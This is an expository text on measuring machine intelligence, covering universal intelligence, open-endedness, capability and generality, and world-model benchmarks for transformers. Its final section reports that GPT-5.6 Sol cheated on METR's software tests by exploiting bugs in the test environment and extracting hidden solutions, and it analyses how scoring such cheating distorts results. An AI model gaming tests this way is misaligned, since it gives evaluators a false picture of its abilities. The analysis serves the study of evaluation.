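The last remedy stops measuring success and asks whether an agent keeps producing things that are new and worth learning from. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined a system as *open-ended*, from the point of view of an observer, if the series of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The series is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any time t, there is always some later item that is harder to predict:

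for every T > t there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

It is learnable if seeing more of the series makes any given later item easier to predict:

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Random patterns of three binary digits fail both conditions. With the logarithmic score, the observer's error is always 3 bits, however many patterns came before. A counter also fails, because once the observer has worked out the rule, no later number is harder to predict than the one before it.

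This definition of open-endedness depends on the observer. Someone who already knows how a system works may find nothing new in what it produces, and someone who can't follow it may find nothing to learn. The definition also uses only the observer's predictions, not the agent's own predictions or successes. If the series consists of goals that an agent sets itself, the agent could be open-ended even if it failed at all of them.

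## Measuring intelligence across many goals and environments

To give an agent a single score for achieving goals, an evaluator has to decide which goals and environments to include and how much each one counts. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to base these decisions on a general principle by including every environment that a computer could simulate and giving simpler environments more weight.

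### Every computable environment

In this framework, the agent sends an action and the environment replies with an observation and a reward. The rewards in any one environment can't add up to more than 1. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and the agent's *universal intelligence* is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π).

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight.

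The formula has no separate term for goals, because rewards are part of the environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for being right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the game rewarded wrong guesses instead, it would be a different environment, and the best policy would be to guess zero or two. Similarly, the corridor robot's building is one environment if the robot earns a reward for docking and another if it earns one for finding the right-hand door shut. The formula therefore uses a single set of weights to account for both how the world works and what the agent should achieve in it.

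An agent may not need to predict anything to succeed in one of these environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. An agent there could do as well as possible even if it were unable to predict anything it sees.

Other environments require the agent to look ahead. One is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward at every step. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next step earns 16 times what resting would earn on that step. All the rewards halve with each step. An agent that only considers its next reward rests forever and collects 1/16 in total, while one that keeps climbing and sliding collects about 1/3.

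A specialist scores very low on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would be useless if someone changed the rules, but Kasparov would still be a strong player. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10<sup>−300</sup> to Deep Blue's score. A simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would beat it by doing slightly better than chance in environments whose shortest programs are 10 or 20 bits long. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would do. They suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

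AIXI, which chooses its actions using the same weights as the measure, gets the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still describes machine intelligence as a continuum that ends in "Universal AI".

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of environments, or working through them from the shortest program upwards. With the second method, the tester would have to reset the agent between environments so that it couldn't learn the order of the test.

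### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests often rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58.

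The simplest hypothesis is sometimes wrong, and then a less intelligent agent may do better. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for saying "yes" and nothing for saying "no". By the thirteenth note, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but the stranger shoots anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. A score based on this game alone would rank that player higher, so a fair measure has to average over many environments.

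*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but doesn't accept the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is somewhat circular, since agents that expect simple patterns do well on this measure partly because it gives more weight to simple environments. Someone who wants a robot for a hospital also cares how well it performs in hospitals, regardless of how many bits it takes to describe a hospital.

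### How the weights change the ranking

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs it. The consequences are easier to see in a finite version of the measure, such as the one in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), where an agent's score is a weighted sum of its performance on a list of tasks. Suppose two robots have the following chances of achieving three goals.

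| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a parcel | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Water the plants | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Find a lost key | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Average with equal weights** | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| **Average with weights 4 : 2 : 1** | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| **Average with weights 1 : 2 : 4** | 0.39 | 0.54 |

If the shortest programs for the three goals take 10, 11 and 12 bits, the weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 and Robot A comes first. In a language where they take 12, 11 and 10 bits, Robot B comes first, so changing the lengths of two of the programs by two bits each is enough to reverse the ranking.

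Changing the programming language adds only a limited number of errors for a predictor like Solomonoff's. It can affect a ranking of agents much more, because a 10-bit difference in program length multiplies or divides a weight by about a thousand.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an extreme case. For any environment μ and any small number ε, there is a reference machine that gives every agent a score between

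½V<sub>μ</sub>(π) and ½V<sub>μ</sub>(π) + ε.

For example, a machine could simulate chess whenever a program begins with 0, and run ordinary programs only if they begin with one particular string of ten bits that starts with 1. All other environments would then have a combined weight of less than 0.001, and Deep Blue would score close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They show that some choice of weights brings AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that for any computable policy, some choice brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, suppose an evaluator takes the weights from the prior that kept the robot from leaving the right-hand corridor, and that always going right earns 0.6 under ordinary weights. Always going right then scores about 0.30, while any policy that starts by going left scores at most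 0.005. If an AIXI with ordinary weights went left, it would rank far below a robot that always goes right.

Legg and Hutter accepted in 2007 that the choice of machine can change how agents compare. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Hibbard suggests that picking the machine with the fewest states may help. Limiting complexity would exclude a machine designed around chess, but might still allow both languages that rank the two robots differently. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that if some class of machines is naturally suited to learning from data, that class can't allow arbitrary weights, which rules out some candidates but doesn't identify the right one.

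### Separate weights for goals

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, lets the evaluator weight goals and environments separately. The agent receives its goal as an input, as a goal-conditioned policy does, and its *pragmatic general intelligence* is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ<sub>g,μ</sub>(T) V<sub>μ,g,T</sub>(π).

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. For example, the goal of docking could have a weight of zero in a building without a dock. V is the expected reward over a period T, and τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over that period and 0 otherwise.

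This formula covers both cases in which success showed that an agent had a model of the world. If ν puts all its weight on one building and γ spreads its weight over many goals, the result is the average version of the test that Richens and colleagues set their agents. If γ puts all its weight on one goal and ν spreads its weight over many changed environments, the result resembles the test for causal models. Legg and Hutter's formula can't distinguish these cases. Goertzel's version isn't presented as objective, since the evaluator supplies both sets of weights.

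A further version divides the reward for each goal by the amount of computation the agent used. This can favour agents that compute very little, even if they achieve their goals less often. Suppose the corridor robot needs 100 units of computation to work out that it should go left, which gives it a 0.8 chance of docking. Its score is 0.008. If another robot uses one unit to toss a coin and has a 0.7 chance of docking, it scores 0.7. Goertzel also suggests treating low resource use as another objective to balance against the rest, which avoids this division.

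Legg and Hutter deliberately exclude the amount of computation an agent uses from their measure of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn from little data, because an agent that needs more data misses rewards while it is learning.

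Goertzel also defines *intellectual breadth* as the entropy of an agent's success across goals and environments. With equal weights and equal effort, Robot A has a breadth of 1.37 bits and Robot B has a breadth of 1.58 bits, which is close to the maximum for three goals. But a robot that achieved each goal one time in a hundred would have the maximum breadth, so we can learn almost nothing from breadth about how well an agent does.

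### Capability and generality

Breadth also treats failure at an easy goal and failure at a hard one alike. Some researchers therefore take difficulty into account and split general intelligence into two quantities. Let ψ(h) be an agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Its *capability* is the area under this curve,

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

*Generality* measures how far the agent's successes are concentrated on the easier tasks. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, counting each level of difficulty equally, its *spread* is

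S = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)),

and its generality is 1/S. A normalised version runs from −1 to 1. The agents in the next table all have the same capability on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the agent solves | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
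| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

If an agent with perfect generality solves one task, it also solves every easier one, so an observer who knows a task's difficulty can predict whether the agent will succeed. Both measures apply to a single agent. Psychologists' traditional measure of general intelligence, the *g factor*, instead describes how strongly scores on different tests correlate across a population, so it can't show that one person is more general than another.

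Capability and generality have been measured in people, animals and machines, with varied results. Among 496 people who attempted 23 maze puzzles, capability and normalised generality had a correlation of only 0.03. Among 48 people who were tested on continuing series of letters, the correlation was 0.36. Two computer programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters were highly capable but less general than most people, because they solved some difficult series of that kind but failed easy ones with other patterns. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 that they had already encountered. Most had low generality, because their success depended little on how many smells they had to remember.

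In another comparison, people, macaques and six image-recognition networks identified objects in distorted pictures. People had the highest capability and generality. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques were consistently right more than 60 per cent of the time, but none of the networks were. The networks date from before 2019, so these results don't show how current systems would perform.

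Spearman's "law of diminishing returns" is the hypothesis that general intelligence plays a smaller role in more able groups. If it held for these measures, more capable agents would tend to be less general. This pattern was clear only among 419 programs that classify flowers, and only under one of two ways of measuring difficulty.

Using difficulty removes the need to weight individual goals, but the tester still has to choose a difficulty scale. Capability is calculated as an area, so each unit of difficulty gets equal weight. If one tester measures a maze's difficulty by its number of steps and another uses the logarithm of that number, long mazes count for much less in the second test, and the ranking of two agents may reverse.

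### Comparing agents without weights

We can rank some agents without choosing any weights. Suppose Robot C's chances of achieving the three goals are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. It is at least as good as Robot A and Robot B on every goal, so it can't score lower than either under any weights. Conversely, an agent that never scores lower than another under any weights must be at least as good on every goal, because all the weight could be on a single goal. Neither Robot A nor Robot B is at least as good as the other on every goal, so which of them ranks higher depends on the weights.

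The larger the goal family, the less often one agent beats another in this way. Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments, every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. If two policies ever act differently in the same situation, we can imagine an environment that rewards only the first policy's choice. For example, a robot that always goes right does better than one that goes left in a building where going left leads to disaster. So an evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights has to leave some environments out.

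An evaluator could also score each agent by its worst result. On the three goals in the table, Robot B comes first because its lowest chance of success is 0.5 and Robot A's is 0.2. Richens and colleagues use a similar standard when they require a low failure rate on every goal. Scoring this way needs no weights, but a single goal can decide the result. If the evaluator drops the lost key goal, the lowest chances are 0.5 for Robot A and 0.6 for Robot B, and the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1.

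### Goals that compete for the same hour

The robots' chances in the table assume that each goal comes up on its own. Suppose instead that each robot must deliver parcels and water plants on the same day, with only an hour of battery. If Robot A splits its hour, its chances fall to 0.5 for the parcels and 0.3 for the plants. Robot B works quickly and has a 0.55 chance at each goal.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
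|---|---|---|
| Average over the two goals, one per day | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Best average when both goals come on the same day | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Robot A gets its 0.45 by spending the whole hour on the parcel and ignoring the plants. The ranking has changed even though neither robot has become better or worse at either goal, so testing one goal at a time can't show how an agent will do when goals compete.

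Robot A now needs the weights as well, like the corridor robot that had to choose between docking and an inspection. On a shared day, it should spend the whole hour on the parcel if that goal has more than about 43 per cent of the weight, split its time if the share is between 29 and 43 per cent, and water the plants if it is below 29 per cent.

Goertzel doubts that we should understand or build real intelligent systems as maximisers of a single utility function. He proposes giving early general AI systems several objectives at once, including survival and human safety, and describes an idealised system that searches for programs that are Pareto optimal for all its goals. For Robot A, this would rule out wandering around for half an hour. Robot A would still need another criterion to choose between its three sensible plans, which are all Pareto optimal because each is better than the others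 on at least one goal or offers a compromise that neither extreme provides.

### Prediction and steering

*If Anyone Builds It* divides intelligence into prediction and "steering", which means bringing about chosen outcomes. It supports this division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It summarizes the theorem as showing, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or acts as if it had probabilities for events and a utility function that ranks outcomes. The utility function, rather than accurate prediction, determines which outcomes it pursues.

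The fable of the fox and the grapes illustrates inefficiency. A fox jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them and lets that failure distort its prediction of their taste, deciding that they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for a tiny fee and the fox refuses. Either the fox wasted energy jumping for grapes it didn't want, or it is now missing a cheap chance to get grapes it does want.

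A mind both predicts and steers, but it needn't do these in separate parts. Some systems mainly do one or the other in a narrow field. The stock market forecasts share prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate. But even a system built only to predict has to choose which calculations to do and in what order, which is a form of steering.

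Hibbard points out that Legg and Hutter's measure is defined only for agents whose utility is the reward they receive from the environment. An agent that skilfully pursued another goal would score as badly as one with no skill.

Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, doubts that either prediction or reward-seeking characterizes minds far beyond the human level. He suggests that such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, in which case predicting the future might matter less to them, and that pursuing reward might be a habit of early minds that live with scarcity. He quotes Matt Mahoney's remark that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, though it is hard to see most of them as reward-seekers or to relate their intelligence to prediction.

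Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and they don't show that the measures would fail. As the stock market example suggests, an evaluator can score a system's forecasts even if forecasting isn't one of its goals. But the doubt makes a low score harder to interpret, since it might reflect a poor choice of test. In his later work, Goertzel treats intelligence as open-ended, with no single number or set of numbers to measure it, and counts skill at achieving goals as one aspect among several.

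### Which events count

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that predictions have an objective score because there is only one reality to check them against. An evaluator of predictions therefore doesn't have to choose a goal, but still has to choose which events to include. Suppose a camera points at the sky. It rains on half of all days, and each of 1,000 small details in the clouds has two equally likely outcomes, independent of the other details and of the rain. Fay knows nothing about rain, but her forecast for each detail is right 51 per cent of the time. Gus forecasts rain or no rain correctly on 80 per cent of days but knows nothing about the details. Both report their probabilities honestly.

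| Events in the test | Fay's gain over pure guessing | Gus's gain over pure guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0 | 0.28 bits a day |
| Rain and 900 cloud details | 0.26 bits a day | 0.28 bits a day |
| Rain and 1,000 cloud details | 0.29 bits a day | 0.28 bits a day |

Under the logarithmic score, Fay wins if the camera records 1,000 details and Gus wins if it records 900. Most people would find Gus's forecasts more useful in either case. An evaluator could give rain more weight, but would then be judging what matters, as with the robots' goals. Gamez's measure involves a similar choice, because it counts every internal state of the agent equally.

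The logarithmic score at least prevents double counting. If the evaluator asks about rain in the garden and rain next door, and the two always occur together, the second question adds nothing to the score of a joint forecast.

A forecaster who knew all the true probabilities would come first, or tie for first, whichever events the evaluator chose. An agent that did as well as possible at every goal would also come first or tie, whichever goals were chosen, provided it faced them one at a time. The choice of events or goals therefore matters most when comparing imperfect agents. When an agent has several goals at once, it may have to give one up for another even if it has perfect foresight, whereas a correct forecast of rain never rules out a correct forecast of the clouds. But a forecaster with only an hour a day to study the sky still has to choose whether to spend it on rain or on clouds.

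## Tests that separate prediction from goal achievement in AI systems

The choice of events to score matters just as much when the forecaster is a neural network. A network may predict the next step correctly almost every time and still make errors that appear only over many steps or on a task it wasn't trained for. Some researchers have looked for such errors by changing the task after training.

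### Taxi rides with detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a line of text with a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks were not given a map. They learned to predict the next direction, and a network could also use its predictions as actions to drive a simulated taxi to a new destination.

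One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, a second from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. The turn that each network rated most likely was legal almost 100 per cent of the time. The first network also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of intersections.

The experimenters then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a legal route to the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes.

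| Training rides | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with altered lengths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Rides in the shortest-route data had about 38 turns on average. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such rides would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by nearly as much, which suggests that almost any detour made this network fail. The random-walks network did much better, probably because its training data already included odd routes through the city.

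Next-move accuracy is a weak test of whether a model has learned a game's rules, because many different positions allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model must have recovered all the rules to predict legal next moves perfectly, but a program can come very close without recovering any. Their example is a Connect-4 board with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and gives all seven columns an equal chance still suggests a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

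Their own test covers more of the route ahead. When two rides reach the same intersection by different streets and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal for both, so a network with a correct map should accept the same ones for each. A perfect map would score 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

### A good map and a poor sense of place

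The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walks network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found a very accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In 89 per cent of tests, they could also recover which intersection a move would lead to.

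To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activity so that it represented a different intersection. For 94 per cent of the intersections they tested, the network then chose the right move for the new position more than half the time.

Beckmann and colleagues also found activity that works like a compass, representing the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The two networks that learned from shortest routes showed nearly the opposite pattern. They had a working compass, but only 13 and 17 per cent of the intersections could be reliably identified from their activity. A network can therefore represent the streets well but fail to head for its goal, or the reverse.

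The random-walks network still made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of its location. It represents about 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the pattern for the current intersection gets weaker and the network may confuse it with another one. It may then choose a turn that exists at the other intersection but not at the current one. Training seldom covered this situation because training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the distorted map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) avoids this problem by choosing test pairs that don't require planning further ahead than the training rides did.

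Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection throughout each ride. This raised the network's success rate from 63 to 72 per cent on a detour test that often forced the least likely legal turn. The result supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed. A smaller network trained on random walks reached 78 per cent without this help, although its map was about as easy to read from its activity as the larger network's. Two networks with similarly accurate maps can therefore differ in how often they reach their destinations.

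### Predicting orbits and predicting forces

The taxi test changed the route but kept the world the same. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead changed what the network had to predict. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets from their earlier positions. In solar systems it hadn't seen before, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

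The network then received a small amount of further training to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r²,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The network's predictions were poor, so the experimenters used a program that searches for a formula to fit them. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)). Three of the five formulas didn't include distance at all. When the experimenters instead trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

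This comparison is partly unfair because the other model received the planet's mass directly and the network did not. A planet's mass affects the force on it but has hardly any effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so representing the mass would have done little to help the network predict paths. But this doesn't explain the missing distance, which the network could have calculated from the positions in its input.

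The experiment did not require the network to act, so the result shows a gap between two kinds of prediction. This gap matters for an agent with many goals because a later goal may depend on a quantity that the agent's earlier predictions did not require. For example, a robot that predicts orbits perfectly could still misjudge how hard to fire its engine.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained several types of network on records of games, and the networks' top-rated moves were legal about 90 per cent of the time. They then gave each network a few yes-or-no labels that depended only on the board, and had it label other games. A network that relies on the board should give two games the same label if they lead to the same board. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, and an identical network with no training on Othello scored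 0.71. On a second test, which measured how well the networks told different boards apart, training lowered the transformer's score from 0.84 to 0.62.

The networks tended to treat two boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. Their training encouraged this, since they only had to predict the next move. The networks that did better on the two tests were also better at learning something new about the board, such as which colour had more pieces. However, a network that groups situations by their legal moves may still have an accurate map. The random-walks taxi network also grouped intersections this way, and Beckmann and colleagues think the grouping reduced the damage when the network confused two intersections, because the chosen turn was often legal at both.

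### Exploring first and answering questions later

None of these networks could choose what to learn about. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents *WorldTest*, a framework in which the agent can. The agent first explores an environment with no reward for as long as it likes, and can return to the starting state at any time. It knows what type of test will follow but not the details. The experimenters then change the environment or add a goal, and score only what the agent does.

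They used this framework to build AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of simple games. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tests:

- **Prediction.** The agent watches a sequence of events with part of the grid hidden, and picks the correct final picture from six options.
- **Change detection.** One of the world's rules changes during the test, and the agent has to identify the moment when it happened. A late answer earns partial credit.
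- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and can no longer start again.

Warrier and colleagues tested five AI models from 2025 and later added Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. The scores below are percentages. The last row describes an agent that picks answers or actions at random, with up to 1,000 steps for each planning task.

| | Prediction | Change detection | Planning |
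|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| Random choices | 16.7 | – | 39.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 beat chance by more in prediction (27 points) than in planning (16 points), although its raw score was higher in planning, where an agent that wanders at random reaches 40 per cent of the goals. The other five models reached fewer planning goals than the random agent, though they may have taken far fewer steps before stopping. The two Gemini models had the same prediction score. Their planning scores differed by 7 points, but that is only three of the 43 problems, and each model attempted each problem once.

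Averaged over the three tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9 per cent and the human baseline was 90.2 per cent. However, the baseline overstates how well a typical person does. About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score, so the baseline counts a pass-or-fail problem as passed if about a quarter of those people passed it.

An agent that could run the program behind each world 10,000 times provides the most direct evidence on whether accurate prediction is enough. No learned model could predict these worlds better than their programs do, yet the agent scored well below the human baseline on all three tests. It used the predictions crudely, searching at most ten steps ahead for a plan and acting at random to detect a change instead of looking for actions that would reveal one.

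While exploring, people often returned to the starting state and repeated nearly the same actions, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one change. The 2025 models rarely did this, but poor exploration explains only part of their difficulty. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82 per cent of the worlds' rules at least once while exploring, compared with 92 per cent for people, yet scored only 26 per cent overall. The models often kept to a rule they had inferred during exploration even when later observations contradicted it.

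Warrier and colleagues compared the six models' scores with their results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The rank correlation was 0.99 for prediction, 0.90 for planning and 0.26 for change detection. Six models are too few to establish a general relation, and a generally more capable model could do better at both prediction and fixing bugs without one ability causing the other.

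### One model and two harnesses

AutumnBench gives the agent its goal, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, the agent must work out the goal itself. It gets no instructions and very little feedback, so it has to explore, learn how the game works and what counts as winning, and then plan. The designers fix the goal in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can set their own goals. It measures whether an agent completes each level and how few actions it needs, but has no separate score for prediction.

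In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on these games on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and sends its actions back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep building on earlier work.

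| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A low score in the Standard harness is weak evidence that a model can't learn how an environment works. Astra may have worked out a game's rules and then failed to write down what it needed later. Similarly, a chess player who had to leave the room after every move, taking only a page of notes, might play badly despite understanding the game.

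TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. It also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores.

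But TNW's title is exaggerated. The reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is Astra's own, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the harness supplies knowledge of the games. Astra still scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, compared with Sol's 7.8, so most of the improvement from Sol to Astra doesn't depend on the change of harness. The agent that scored 99.9 per cent was the model together with its memory, just as a person playing chess relies on remembering the last move.

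Some evidence suggests that Astra's success involved prediction. In its notes, Astra used its own shorthand to record each game's rules, the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. In another harness that let it run code, it wrote a program for one maze game to compare its predictions with what it observed. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, which makes success by trial and error unlikely. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and no randomness, so the scores can't measure how well Astra estimates probabilities.

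### Which goal a success score measures

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions.

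METR summarises a model's performance as a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the model itself works. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. R&D World gives the time horizon estimates for three ways of treating attempts that involved cheating.

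| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating also removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is one reason the middle estimate is so uncertain.

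A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model solves four tasks out of ten as intended, cheats on another four and fails the last two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts. The first figure measures success at the goal of writing working software by the rules, and the second at the goal of getting a passing result by any means. Regret also depends on this choice, because the best achievable result changes if cheating is allowed.

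Achieving each of the two goals is also evidence of a different predictive ability. Solving a task properly is evidence that the model knows how the software will behave, while finding a hidden solution is evidence that it knows something about the test environment, though it may know very little about the software. An evaluator who mistook a hidden solution for a proper one could overestimate how well the model would do in a job with no hidden answers to find. The final result may look the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to examine how the model reached it. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text the model writes as it reasons, which may reveal an attempt to cheat that is not visible in the finished work.
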